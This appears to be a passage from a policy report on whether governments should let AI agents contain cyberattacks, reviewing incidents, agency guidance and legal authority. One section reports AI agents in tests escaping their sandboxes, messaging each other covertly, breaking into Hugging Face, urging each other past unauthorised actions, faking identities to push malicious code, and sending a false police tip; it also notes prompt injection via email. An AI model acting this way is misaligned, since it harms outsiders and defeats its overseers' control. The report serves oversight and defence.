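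However, the NCSC's estimate is of what organisations could prevent if they followed the advice, and the repair figures show how often they don't. In October 2026 the FBI removed an Accenture contractor after blaming a breach on the contractor's failure to install an available fix (DiMolfetta, 2026, *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*). The amount of patching is also likely to grow. The Record reported that the NCSC has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers flaws hidden for years.

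An agent could do much of the work in ordinary practice. It could list the machines open to the internet, match them to CISA's catalogue and test each patch on a copy before a person approves its installation. The objection is therefore much stronger against automatic containment than against using AI for patching. It also doesn't apply to zero-days, although dividing a network into separate parts can limit the damage from those.

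The agencies with the worst basic security have the most to gain from an agent that contains attacks, but they are the least prepared to use one. An agency that doesn't know who uses its servers should list its machines and their users before it buys an agent that can disconnect them.

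## Incidents caused by automated action and by slow human action

Governments publish very little about how often automated defence goes wrong, so arguments about delegating decisions to software tend to rest on a few famous failures. In some, software acted on thousands of machines before anyone could stop it; in others, people had the means to prevent an attack but didn't use them in time; and several involved both.

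### The worm that installed patches

In August 2003 Blaster, a worm that copied itself from machine to machine, was spreading through a Windows flaw for which Microsoft had issued a patch the month before. An unknown programmer then released a second worm, Welchia, which got in through the same flaw but tried to repair the damage. It removed Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for other computers to infect.

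Welchia, a defensive worm, spread without authorisation from the computers' owners. Its search for new machines flooded networks with traffic, and web services on 50,000 US Navy and Marine Corps PCs almost stopped, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The security researcher Weaver (2003) passed on a report that three-quarters of that network was unusable, and hoped the incident would be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. The Navy said the next afternoon that it had contained the worm (Route Fifty, *Navy fences in Welchia worm*, 2003). Some other federal agencies lost their internet connections, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Attack of the worms* (2003).

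On 23 September the Welchia worm disrupted the State Department, which had already encountered it in August. The system that checks visa applicants against law enforcement records stopped working for nine hours, during which no American embassy could issue a visa, according to ESJ's *State Department Blames Welchia Virus for Shutdown* (2003). The worm had not damaged the system. A spokesperson quoted in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* said the worm had slowed the network to a crawl and that the department had cut communications between its domestic and overseas offices while it cleaned up. Human decisions to contain the worm therefore probably caused some of the nine-hour outage.

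The Welchia worm caused harm by taking a sensible action on a great many machines at once, with no way to measure how much traffic each network could carry. Better judgement about threats would not have made it safe, because the flaw was real, the patch was genuine, and unpatched machines were in danger.

The Navy instead blamed itself for patching too slowly. It had spent about a month testing Microsoft's patch and was preparing to install it when Welchia arrived. Captain Chris Christopher, one of the network's managers, told Route Fifty that the Navy had been erring on the side of caution: "Usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." The incident can therefore support an argument against automated patching or for faster patching.

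### The CrowdStrike update

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches for intruders on computers around the world. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a small update to help Falcon detect new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the update used 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. When Falcon tried to read the 21st, it read a part of memory it should not have touched. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer, which usually crashed again on restarting.

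Microsoft estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that kept crashing often couldn't download the correction. Technicians had to start many of them by hand and delete the faulty file. By 29 July, the number of Windows machines reporting to CrowdStrike was back to about 99% of its level before the update. That count includes machines that never crashed, so it doesn't show that technicians had repaired 99% of those that did.

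The outage occurred because a security product failed for many customers at once, and it involved neither an AI agent nor an attacker. The US Social Security Administration closed its local offices for the day, and many family doctors in England could not open patients' records. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

CrowdStrike's customers had authorised its Falcon software but had little say over this update. Many had chosen to run a slightly older version so that other companies would encounter any faults first. That setting applied only to the main program, while the frequent small updates, including this one, went to all customers at once. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued CrowdStrike for gross negligence. It also sued for trespass, arguing that it had never agreed to the change.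 CrowdStrike replied that Delta had been slow to recover and that their contract limited CrowdStrike's liability. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia let most of the case go ahead.

Asking a person at each customer to approve the update would probably have achieved little. CrowdStrike's own checking software had passed it because of a separate fault, and a customer's staff would have had no obvious reason to object. Sending the update to a few thousand machines first would have exposed the problem, because the machines crashed at once. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing these updates in stages and has given customers some control over when they arrive. Some machines therefore get new protection later, but an hour's delay would have been enough to catch a fault this obvious.

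### AI agents that left their tests

The AI incidents of 2026 mostly happened while companies and government researchers were testing how well models could attack computers. The agents went beyond the practice targets that the testers had authorised them to attack.

The most serious case began at OpenAI, with agents that were meant to work separately and without internet access. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that over May and June they found ways around both restrictions and started leaving one another messages on a shared internal service. In July they used their internet access to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to a test they had been given. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data.

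People were slow to grasp what was happening. One OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and some of the messages in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. They removed exposed passwords and finished rebuilding the service on 8 July, by which time the agents were back online. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. An OpenAI alert on 19 July led investigators to the agents, and the company linked them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day, eight weeks after the first unintended internet access.

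OpenAI reports that agents with a seemingly impossible task rarely gave up, and that some took bigger and bigger risks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. A defensive agent could get into a similar position if it were told to remove an intruder but had no permitted way to do so. It would need a way to report failure and stop.

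In another exchange, an agent paused because it recognised an action was unauthorised. A second agent then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline. A government that runs several agents together has to make sure one agent's go-ahead never counts as approval.

Anthropic found four incidents of its own. Anthropic explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traced the mistake to a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner. Responsibility is harder to assign here than in the OpenAI case, because the models were allowed to attack anything in the simulation and had been misinformed about where it ended. A defensive agent with an out-of-date list of its owner's machines could make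 the same kind of error.

Dunton (2026) reported in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that AISI deliberately ran its July test with the internet connected, and that the agents that tried to tamper with an open-source project also created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept their malicious code. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances*. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute reported that it later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. Reminding an agent which systems belong to others may therefore do little unless something also blocks it from reaching them.

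*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. In one case, a small Claude model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, October 2026), the police system marked the tip as spam, so it did little damage, but the police called the two months it took to detect and report the incident "unacceptable".

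The known consequences of these incidents are mostly delays and extra work. OpenAI locked away the model chiefly responsible and postponed some training, and Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Both companies also gave software more power to intervene. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic monitor that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and only then alerts a person. This is an easy case for delegated containment, because wrongly ending a test does little harm and somebody can run it again.

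No public case from 2026 appears to show a defensive AI agent disrupting a government or infrastructure network. The incidents in Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, for example, are all attacks or tests that got out of hand. The lack of cases is only slightly reassuring, because the government systems that Nayak and colleagues found could raise alerts but not act on them, so they had little opportunity to cause an outage. An agency whose agent did cause one might also call it a technical fault.

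### WannaCry and the patch that waited

On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that carried ransomware, infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched on 14 March. The National Health Service (NHS) was badly affected, though not specifically targeted, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

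The worm locked staff out of some machines at 34 of England's 236 NHS trusts, which run hospitals and other services. It also infected almost 600 family doctors' practices. The NHS cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and in five areas emergency patients had to travel further for treatment. That evening a security researcher activated a "kill switch" in the worm, which stopped it from locking more machines. The NHS took about a week to return to normal. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million, including £19 million for lost care, with nearly all the rest for IT work afterwards.

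Each trust was responsible for its own patching. NHS Digital, the health service's central IT body, had sent alerts about the patch in March and April. It had also inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none passed, but it had no power to make them fix anything.

Automatic patching would probably have protected most of the office computers, which ran a version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. It would have done less for equipment such as scanners, because the manufacturers often managed the software and hospital staff could not update it themselves. An AI agent working for the hospital would have faced the same obstacle.

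During WannaCry, people also took containment too far. Another 46 trusts suffered disruption without being infected, more than the number that were infected. In some cases this was because they had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution. If an automated system had done this, it would be a standard example of the danger of delegation. The trusts had received no central advice early enough to know whether the shutdowns were necessary. The health department had a plan for such an attack but had never rehearsed it with local organisations, and at first it was unclear who was in charge.

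### A breach at the FBI

The United States had several serious government breaches in autumn 2026, but the cause of most was still uncertain in early December. The CIA and at least two other spy agencies lost some unclassified information. Investigators suspected China but had not confirmed it, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). ABC News' *USDA hit with cyberattack* (2026) reported that an attack on the Agriculture Department affected a tool for paying farmers. The theft of FBI staff records is more useful here because the bureau has said publicly what went wrong.

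ShinyHunters, a criminal group, broke into the FBI's jobs site through a flaw in PeopleSoft, a program for managing staff. A patch was available, but nobody had installed it, according to Kovacs (2026) in *FBI Blames Contractor's Missed Patch for ShinyHunters Breach*. The intruders obtained personal details of thousands of employees. These reportedly included medical records and operatives' addresses, according to Kanchwala in *Accenture Contractor Removed By FBI After Oracle PeopleSoft Breach Exposed Employee Data*.

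Winter and Satter (2026) reported in *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* that an outside company managed the platform and that on 5 October the FBI removed the Accenture contractor it held responsible. Removing one person doesn't explain why a single missed patch could expose so much, or why no second check caught it. Critics also faulted the department's oversight when an unpatched server led to a breach of student data in the Australian state of Victoria, according to iTnews' *Unpatched server behind Vic student data breach*.

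Automation is well suited to preventing this kind of failure. Installing a patch on a jobs site might have taken the site down for a few hours and inconvenienced applicants. But the FBI would have had to give an AI agent access to a system run by another company, and somebody would still have had to add the site to the agent's list.

Faster patching or containment would have helped much less in another breach that came to light that autumn. Intruders had access to Pentagon personnel records for about nine months before anybody discovered them, according to *Pentagon personnel breach — undetected for months — renews cyber standard scrutiny* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Authority to cut off an intruder within seconds helps only after a person or program has detected the intruder.

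### Scale, recovery and blame

| Case | Reach | Recovery | Known cost | Who took the blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia | 50,000 Navy PCs; all US visas for nine hours | About a day for the Navy | No reliable figure | The worm's author, and the Navy's own caution |
| CrowdStrike | 8.5 million machines | About ten days for most | $5.4 billion at large US companies | CrowdStrike |
| OpenAI's agents | Dozens of Hugging Face servers | Copied data may be impossible to recall | Delayed training, extra security work | OpenAI |
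| WannaCry in the NHS | 80 of 236 trusts | About a week | £92 million | The health department, the NHS and North Korea |
| FBI jobs site | Thousands of employees | Stolen records are gone for good | No reliable figure | A contractor |

CrowdStrike's faulty update disabled about 40 times as many computers as WannaCry infected worldwide. WannaCry spread by finding unpatched machines one by one, whereas CrowdStrike's customers had given the company standing access to their machines so that it could update them quickly. The faulty update went out through that same access. An AI agent that one supplier ran across a whole government would have similar reach.

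The damage from the two automated outages was mostly easier to undo. Technicians could restart a crashed computer, and an embassy could issue a visa the next day. This was more because of what the software did than because it was automated. An automated agent that wrongly deleted records could do permanent damage, and OpenAI's agents copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public collection. Late action at the FBI had permanent effects because the attackers were after information. An employee whose home address has leaked, for example, may have to move.

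How easily an action can be undone also depends on how many people are available to undo it. Deleting one file from one computer takes a few minutes, but deleting it from thousands of computers, many of them in locked rooms or at unstaffed sites, took days. An official deciding whether an action is reversible should therefore ask how long it would take to reverse everywhere at once.

Blame is less one-sided than Chismon's remark about company directors suggests. Organisations get a good deal of blame for delay when investigators can identify a patch that nobody installed. Amyas Morse, then head of the National Audit Office, said basic security could have prevented WannaCry and that the department and the NHS had to "get their act together", according to *NHS cyber attack*, a page from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator. An official who waits half an hour to confirm an alert leaves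 no such obvious evidence, so officials may have a stronger incentive to delay containing an attack than to delay installing a patch.

Openness also seems to affect how people react. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, yet its chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Philadelphia police had suffered far less but objected to how long they had waited to be told. A government that delegates containment will sometimes cut off a legitimate user, and telling that user promptly may do a lot to preserve support for the arrangement.

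### Why these cases can't give rates

The gap between the $5.4 billion and the £92 million doesn't show that automation is the greater danger, because the first figure covers hundreds of large companies in one country and the second covers one health service. More importantly, neither comes with a count of the times nothing went wrong.

News reports can understate the harm caused by slow human action. Suppose 1,000 agencies let software isolate office machines, and in one year it stops 200 break-ins and causes four serious outages. Another 1,000 agencies face the same attacks, wait for a person each time, and suffer all 200 break-ins. If the intruders steal data quietly, perhaps ten of those break-ins become public. A newspaper reader would count four failures of automation and only ten of the 200 failures caused by delay, and would read nothing about the 200 break-ins that the software stopped.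 Similarly, hardly any of the 80 million requests that Britain's Protective DNS blocked in 2019 could have made a news story.

Incident records can also understate the harm from automated action, because most wrongful actions are small. A clerk loses access to a computer for an hour, the helpdesk restores it, and nobody outside the office hears about it. If an agent wrongly cut off access like this hundreds of times a day, the total harm could exceed that of a famous outage, even though no single case would be worth studying.

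Famous failures also make earlier decisions look worse than they were. WannaCry cost £92 million, or about £390,000 per trust if spread evenly over 236 trusts. Suppose that installing the patch immediately had carried a 5% chance of breaking an important system. A trust that knew the attack was coming should have installed it unless the breakage would have cost more than £7.8 million. But nobody knew that in March 2017. If the chance of such an attack had been one in ten, the threshold would have been £780,000, and a hospital with fragile old software might reasonably have waited to test the patch first, although a two-month wait would have been much harder to defend.

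The cases are better evidence of how things go wrong. One clear example is enough to show that something can happen, and these cases show that a defensive product can disable more machines than a major attack and that agents can get round restrictions their makers thought adequate.

Two of the AI investigations come closer to giving rates because someone also kept records of the uneventful runs. AISI ran its challenge 122 times, and agents took unsanctioned action in ten runs, or about 8%. The rate varied widely between models, and the task was a hard hacking challenge with safety measures switched off, so the average can't predict how a defensive agent would behave in a ministry. Anthropic used Claude to search 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, and found no incident as serious as the four it already knew about. A government could estimate similar rates for defensive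 software if it recorded every time the software isolated a system or blocked an account, including the times nobody complained, and had someone check a sample against what staff later learned.

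## What national cyber agencies advise delegating

National cyber agencies investigate many intrusions that never become public, so their advice may draw on experience that published incident reports leave out. The advice is still judgement, and the agencies seldom publish the evidence behind it. They broadly agree that AI can help to analyse attacks and look for weaknesses. They are much less clear about whether an AI agent should disconnect a machine during an attack.

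### Why attackers can delegate more

Dave Chismon's *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) sets out the case for caution. The post opens with a maxim from the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker mostly faces technical questions, such as whether a working exploit exists for a particular flaw. The answer is usually clear, which suits automated tools, and an attacker whose attempt fails may only need to try again.

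Defenders rarely get such clear answers, and their mistakes can disrupt live systems. Chismon therefore concludes, as Martin reported, that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

The argument is strongest for containment. It applies less to finding flaws, where a defender gets a signal almost as clear as the attacker's, as in DARPA's contest, and can work on a copy of the system. The NCSC has been more hopeful about this kind of work. The AI Security Institute's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduced a joint post with the NCSC on whether AI could bring "game-changing improvements", including in hardening systems and detecting threats.

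Chismon's conclusion about people also goes further than the NCSC's own practice. The agency's Protective DNS service blocked 80 million requests in 2019 without a person assessing each one. Software applies the blocklist, and the NCSC is accountable for the service. An official can be accountable for a whole class of actions in the same way, but needs good evidence about how often those actions go wrong.

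### Five factors and three actions

Chismon's post offers five factors for judging how risky it is to automate an action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. The table defines each factor in plain terms and applies it to three actions. The entries are illustrative and do not come from the NCSC.

| Factor | Summarising threat reports | Isolating a laptop | Patching a hospital's records system |
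|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (how many people or systems the action affects) | A few analysts | One user | Every ward |
| Impact (how much harm a mistake does) | A wasted search or a missed warning | A few hours of lost work | Delayed treatment |
| Criticality (how much depends on the system) | Little | Usually little | A great deal |
| Predictability (how well anyone can foresee the result) | Fair | High | Low if old software connects to it |
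| Reversibility (how quickly and completely someone can undo it) | Easy, if somebody checks the original | Minutes | Hours for the patch, but nobody can undo the delay in treatment |

Summarising is low-risk only if the agent can do nothing else. The cyber agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) warn that attackers can hide instructions in an email that cause a mail-monitoring agent to download malicious software. An agent that summarises reports and also has permission to install programs could be attacked in the same way.

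An agent with permission to isolate one laptop can usually isolate all 20,000 in a department. Isolating a laptop looks safe in the table because the table rates a single isolation, so the official should rate everything the permission allows. A cap on isolations per hour would reduce how many laptops the agent could isolate at once.

For the hospital, all the factors favour human approval. But they measure only the harm from acting, and leaving the flaw unpatched may do more harm. Before WannaCry, NHS trusts left a patch uninstalled for up to two months, and many of the systems they were slow to change would have scored badly on this table. The factors therefore help identify actions that are safe to delegate, but a bad score doesn't show that waiting for a person is safer.

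The hospital can also improve some of its scores. An agent could test the patch on a copy of the system, which makes the result more predictable, and prepare a way to remove the patch. Staff could then install it on one ward first, at a time they choose.

No single party can fill in the whole table. The hospital knows how much depends on its records system, while the suppliers of the agent and the records software know more about how their products might fail.

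### Britain's planned Cyber Shield

Two months before Chismon's post, the NCSC had described a much more ambitious future. Its Cyber Shield would pair "red" agents, which probe systems for weaknesses, with "blue" agents, which defend them in real time. In the Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield* account, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, listed six functions that the system would need:

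1. Agents reliable and explainable enough for users to trust them with significant changes in real time.
2. A secure way for agents to cooperate, under national control or that of individual organisations.
3. Automated discovery and mitigation of weaknesses.
4. Sharing between organisations, so that one agent can detect and contain a threat that another has met.
5. Automated scans of important internet addresses, to show how exposed the country is.
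6. Rapid mitigation across the whole country, such as blocking malicious web domains.

Automated scanning already exists in some form, but fully autonomous fixing does not, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The NCSC acknowledged that some functions need significant research progress. It wants agents to find weaknesses first and only later move towards fixing them automatically, as Conventus Law's *UK National Cyber Security Centre calls for input* explains. In October the agency added a chapter on AI to its research problem book (NCSC, 2026).

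The July plan gave no dates, but in May Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that includes the NCSC, spoke of a capability that would be operational within five years, according to Digital Watch's *GCHQ outlines AI-driven cyber defence programme for protecting critical infrastructure*. Chismon's post is compatible with the plan because it describes what is safe now. Chismon also warned organisations not to wait for agentic defence "to roll in and protect them".

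Haigh's outline does not say who would be in charge when interests conflict. The agents might run national operations or answer to individual organisations. Suppose the NCSC sees intruders moving through ten hospitals and wants all ten to isolate their records systems, but one hospital's limits forbid it. The outline has no rule for whether the national operation would override those limits, although a national system would matter most in such a case.

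Sharing between agents would also spread mistakes. If one agent wrongly reported a supplier's web domain as malicious, a national blocking system could block the domain for every hospital that orders from that supplier.

Practitioners who spoke to Computer Weekly welcomed the idea but doubted that organisations could use it soon. Michael Adjej of Illumio said old equipment and slow patching would stop defence from working at machine speed, and that public bodies might struggle to pay for it. Kevin Marriott of Immersive asked whether anyone would act on the weaknesses a national scanner found, or whether the findings would "disappear into the abyss". Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said testers commonly find weak passwords and wrong settings, and that most victims are not compromised by sophisticated AI attacks.

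All three work for companies that sell security products or services, so they have some commercial interest in pointing out gaps, but the patching records support them. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the known exploited flaws in 2025, a system that finds more flaws will add to the backlog unless it also helps fix them.

MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) is more dismissive, and urges defenders to stop trying to "fight AI with AI". It points out that WannaCry spread between networks by itself in 2017. It estimates that the worm reached 3 to 16 million computers, but locked only a couple of hundred thousand because of the kill switch. By that estimate, WannaCry may have reached as many computers as CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed, while disabling far fewer.

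Fast attacks are therefore not new, and an ordinary patch stopped this one wherever somebody had installed it. But WannaCry relied on one flaw, so one patch was enough, whereas an attacking agent can try many different routes into the same network.

### Low-risk tasks or faster containment

The Five Eyes agencies are the most cautious. On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies. They advise organisations to consider simpler tools first and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also advise requiring human approval before an agent takes a high-impact action, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. The people who design or operate the system, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

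They also recommend graduated autonomy, in which an organisation gives an agent more freedom in stages and withdraws that freedom after failures. The NCSC's summary adds that an organisation should decide in advance who owns the agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it. An agent the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

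This guidance covers all kinds of agents, including those that handle purchasing or customer support, and has no separate rules for agents that respond to attacks. Waiting for approval is riskier for a defensive agent, because an intruder may finish the attack in the meantime, whereas a purchasing agent's wait makes an order late.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* is ambiguous about when AI can act without human approval. It recommends approval for "high impact or state-changing actions", but allows autonomous actions that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". It also suggests that AI could run several response playbooks, or standard sets of steps, at machine speed. Isolating a laptop changes the laptop's state, so read literally, the first rule requires approval. But isolation is also narrow and reversible, so the second would allow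 AI to do it alone if it had been preapproved. The most sensible reading is that approving a playbook counts as approving the steps in it, but the directorate doesn't say so. Departments could therefore give AI different amounts of autonomy and still claim to follow the advice.

In October 2026, CISA, the US National Security Agency and the standards body NIST listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which AI agents go wrong, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026). A department that lets an agent isolate machines needs both a way to isolate the agent and staff who can then defend the network without it. Under the Australian guidance, organisations should test how their defence would continue if the AI failed.

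By December the emphasis had moved to speed. CISA urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, as Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported. The database server that intruders reached at a US federal agency in 2024 shows how differently these documents would treat the same decision:

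| Advice | Could an AI agent isolate the server without waiting? |
|---|---|
| Five Eyes, May 2026 | No, if the agency rates the isolation as high-impact |
| Australian Signals Directorate, 2026 | Unclear: it changes the server's state, but someone could preapprove it |
| Cyber Shield, July 2026 | Eventually, if the owner's limits allow it |
| Chismon's five factors, September 2026 | Probably not, because other applications depend on the server |
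| CISA, late 2026 | Not settled, but a named person with advance permission could do it at once |

An agency can start with low-risk AI tasks and still contain attacks faster, because CISA's call for advance authorisation does not require AI. It can give its night staff permission to isolate a server without ringing a manager. This removes the wait for approval, but staff still need time to read the alert, and it does little for an agency with no night staff or more alerts than its analysts can read. Such an agency has to hire people, let software contain some attacks or accept that some intruders will complete their attacks.

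Whether software may contain an intrusion under the Five Eyes advice depends on what "low-risk" means. If it means that a mistake by the agent would do little harm, isolating an office laptop qualifies. If it means that little is at stake overall, hardly any containment qualifies, because a laptop that an intruder may control is already serious. The agencies should say which meaning they intend, since it could determine whether a department's agent acts overnight.

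The agencies recommend that agents stop and refer the matter to a person when a situation is unclear. That works for an agent that pays invoices, but when a defensive agent stops, the intruder stays connected. Intruders can also make a situation unclear on purpose. The safer default may be to isolate an office machine briefly until somebody looks at it, but to leave a grid controller running. The owner would have to choose a default for each kind of machine in advance.

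The agencies also suggest that several agents could jointly approve actions of moderate risk. This would help only if the agents tend to make different mistakes, and agents built on the same model may not. During OpenAI's incident, one agent told another to go ahead with an action it had recognised as unauthorised.

### Four principles for machine-speed defence

*Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, from Canada's Balsillie School of International Affairs, tries to turn general advice into rules that engineers could build into systems. Its authors, Abbas Yazdinejad, Hadis Karimipour and Jatin Nathwani, start from what they call a governance latency gap. A power grid may need to isolate a compromised substation within milliseconds, but authorising that takes minutes or longer. They conclude that people must exercise control when designing the system, and propose four principles.

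**Bounded autonomy.** The operator declares an "autonomy envelope", the paper's version of pre-authorised limits. It lists permitted actions, equipment the agent may never alter, a time limit on each action and a safe state to fall back on. The time limit is a useful addition because an isolation that expires can't go unnoticed for weeks. The operator would check that the envelope is complete and clearly bounded, and that someone can trace each action to a rule. An envelope could pass all three tests and still be unwise, as in the mistaken ransomware alarm that Kang and colleagues described.

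**Escalation thresholds.** The agent must ask a person, or drop to a mode with less authority, if too much time has passed, its confidence is too low, the risk is too high or the effect on outsiders is too large. Any one of these conditions is enough, so false escalations add up. If each condition wrongly triggered in 10% of routine cases, independently of the others, the agent would escalate about 34% of those cases (1 − 0.9⁴). Reviewers who receive that many needless requests may stop reading them closely.

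The thresholds also conflict with the paper's example. Isolating a substation is urgent because failures could cascade through the grid, but isolating it may also affect other operators connected to that grid. The action could therefore exceed the threshold for outside effects and need a person's approval, which can't come within milliseconds. The fallback mode avoids the wait, but the paper doesn't explain how an agent with less authority would stop the cascade. An operator would have to agree on some emergency isolations with neighbouring operators beforehand.

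An AI agent should be auditable, meaning that independent investigators can reconstruct what it observed, how it assessed the situation and what it did from records that nobody can secretly alter. Such records would make it possible to check samples of its work. But the Five Eyes agencies note that logs can be huge and repetitive, and that an agent may act differently when it gets an apparently identical request. If an agent disconnects a server, even a perfect record can't show what an intruder would have done had the server stayed connected.

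**Cross-border coordination.** Operators in different countries should notify one another of automated actions, share standards for envelopes and audits, and agree on communication channels. The paper warns that if one country's agent isolates a substation or reroutes traffic, it could disrupt a neighbour's grid before any diplomat could explain the action, and the neighbour might take it for an attack.

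The warning is plausible for countries that share a power grid, but it rests on a stylised scenario, with no data and no cited case of this happening. It matters much less for an office laptop. Where the warning applies, it changes who should decide, because a government can accept the risk of a power cut for its own citizens, but people across the border may bear part of the loss and have no vote in that government.

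Coordination also carries a risk, because the detail a neighbour needs to believe that an outage was accidental could help an attacker predict how the defence will react. Governments that trust each other can probably share audit records. Rivals may be able to set up little more than a hotline, even though a misunderstanding between them would be more dangerous.

The paper also compares G7, OECD and United Nations frameworks on AI and cyber security. It finds that they agree on values such as accountability and safety but give no practical guidance on what an automatic defence may do. The paper proposes its own framework, but nobody has published results from a network that uses it.

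### What guidance cannot show

Agreement among agencies is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because the documents repeat one shared judgement. Six agencies wrote the Five Eyes guidance together, the NCSC then summarised it, and the Australian guidance refers readers to it.

Neither the Five Eyes guidance nor the Australian guidance gives figures on how often agents wrongly isolate machines or how many attacks succeed while defenders wait for approval. The advice to keep a person in the loop for high-impact actions may well be right, but nobody outside the agencies can tell whether it rests on failed trials or on general caution. The Five Eyes agencies admit that gaps in current testing make it "nearly impossible" to validate the security of agents reliably. That is a good reason to be careful with agents and to doubt anyone who confidently classifies tasks as safe or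 unsafe, including the agencies themselves.

Advice also goes out of date quickly. When Martin reported Chismon's argument in September, nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the surge in patches. By late November the NCSC was reporting a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. A department that set its agent's limits in summer, assuming attacks were stable, would have needed to revisit them before the end of the year.

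The agencies could supply some of the missing evidence themselves. The Australian Signals Directorate tells buyers to demand "quantified evidence based on operational use" from suppliers rather than rely on demonstrations. Governments could hold their own programmes to that standard. The NCSC plans to test Cyber Shield with defenders in government and critical sectors before expanding it, and could publish how often the agents acted, how often they were wrong and how long each mistake took to reverse. These totals would tell attackers little, but would give a hospital something better than general advice when it decides whether to let an agent isolate its laptops.

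## Who has legal authority to accept the risk

Before an AI agent can isolate a government server, somebody with legal authority has to allow it and answer for the result. Advice from a cyber agency doesn't give that permission. Few laws mention AI agents in cyber defence, so the authority mostly comes from older rules about who is responsible for a government's computers.

### American civilian agencies

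The U.S. Code makes the head of each federal agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the risk and potential harm of unauthorised access, disruption or destruction. This duty also covers systems that contractors run for the agency. The FBI removed a contractor after the theft of its staff records, but the government was still legally responsible for protecting those records.

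A duty to provide proportionate protection allows agency heads to accept some risk. The duty applies less clearly when the agency's own AI agent causes an outage, because the statute refers to unauthorised disruption and the agency had authorised the agent. The statute therefore instructs agency heads more clearly to stop attacks than to keep services running while they do so.

Under Circular A-130, from the White House budget office, and NIST's risk management framework, a senior "authorising official" decides whether each system may operate, so agency heads don't assess every system themselves. Staff describe the system's protections, assessors test them, and the official considers the remaining, or "residual", risk. The official accepts that risk by signing the authorisation, and is the risk owner for most federal systems. The official can delegate the preparation but not the signature,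 and only government personnel can hold the role.

NIST tells authorising officials to consider the risk to individuals, other organisations and the nation as well as to the agency. An official who did this would count the whole £2 million loss in the earlier example, not just the department's share. But the official works for the department, hears from its staff when a service goes down, and may never meet the people whose records an intruder steals.

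AI agents are also hard to fit into a process that relies on an official's signature. Giving an agent the power to disconnect machines is a big enough change that the official ought to review the authorisation. The supplier may then update the model every few weeks. Requiring a new signature after each update would often leave the agency running an old version, but without one the authorisation would cover a model that the assessors never tested.

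The U.S. Code's *Authority and functions of the Director and the Secretary* sets out who can overrule an agency. The director of the budget office oversees security policy, and the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue binding directives, which CISA prepares and manages. Agency heads must comply, so an authorising official can't choose to leave a flaw open past CISA's deadline. CISA's patching directive limits the risk an agency may accept by delaying a fix, but sets no similar limit on the disruption the agency may cause by acting.

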